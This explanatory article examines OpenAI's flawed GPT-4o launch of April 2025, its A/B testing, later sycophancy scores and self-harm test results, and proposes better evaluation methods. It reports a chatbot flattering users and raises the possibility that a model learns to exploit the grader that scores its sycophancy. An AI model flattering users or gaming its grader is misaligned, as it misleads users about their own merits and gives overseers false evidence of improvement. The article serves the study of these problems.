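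Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model. Some of them reported that HH "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem but did not raise it in the formal review.

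OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well and satisfied trial users. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

After complaints from users, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on the Monday. But that version had the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

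A/B tests usually compare a new version with the current one, so a chatbot can become slightly more flattering with each update and win every time. Testers would notice a gradual change more easily if they also compared each candidate with a much older version and counted the flattering answers in both.

### Launch decisions since the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models earlier and add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

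When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results for sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader scored the model in training and in the tests, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader overlooks. People could check this by labelling a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

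OpenAI may release a model even if it scores worse than its predecessor on a safety test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of two models that the company released in ChatGPT in August 2026. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the larger model's messages broke OpenAI's policies, three times the 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online trials, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

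As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead when a trial with users gave better results than another source of evidence. This time OpenAI used the trial to look for harmful answers, which is much more relevant than whether users liked them. The new model also did better in the simulations than the version ChatGPT had used in May, which scored 85.2%.

How reassuring the trial is depends on its size. Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer about self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the new model in three. A trial with 100,000 conversations for each model would produce, on average, one harmful answer from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million each, the averages would be 10 and 30, and the increase would probably be clear.

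OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of whether the model encourages users under 18 to become emotionally reliant on it. Astra did better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two August models. Astra's ability to hack and act autonomously, not concerns about flattery, also led OpenAI to introduce alignment tests that can block a model from wider use inside the company.

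OpenAI still has commercial reasons to value what users like. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

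Frequent use is not good evidence that people benefit, though. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but a company that judged satisfaction only by how often people returned would count these heavy users among its most satisfied.

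### Who was right about GPT-4o

The trial users were right about which answers they liked at the time, but someone who has just been praised can't easily tell whether they deserved it or whether the chatbot praises everyone. The expert testers, who correctly thought something was wrong, were better placed to notice a pattern that a user might miss in one pleasant answer. They knew OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and had spent a long time with the model.

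Users also disagreed among themselves. HH won the A/B test, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. A new version wins a simple vote if 60% of users slightly prefer it, even if the other 40% find it unbearable. OpenAI could learn more by also asking how strongly people feel and reading comments from those who dislike it.

One failed launch is not enough to show that testers should always make the final decision on a launch. People remember this warning because it proved correct, and testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI could measure testers' precision and recall by having each tester privately predict specific problems before a launch, then comparing the predictions with what emerges over the following months. The data would accumulate slowly, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

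A tester's unease is a good reason to collect more labels before launching. In April 2025 OpenAI could have taken 300 answers from HH and 300 from the version it was replacing, and asked people to mark the flattering ones without knowing which version had written them. That sample would have been large enough to show a rise in flattering answers from 10% to 20%.
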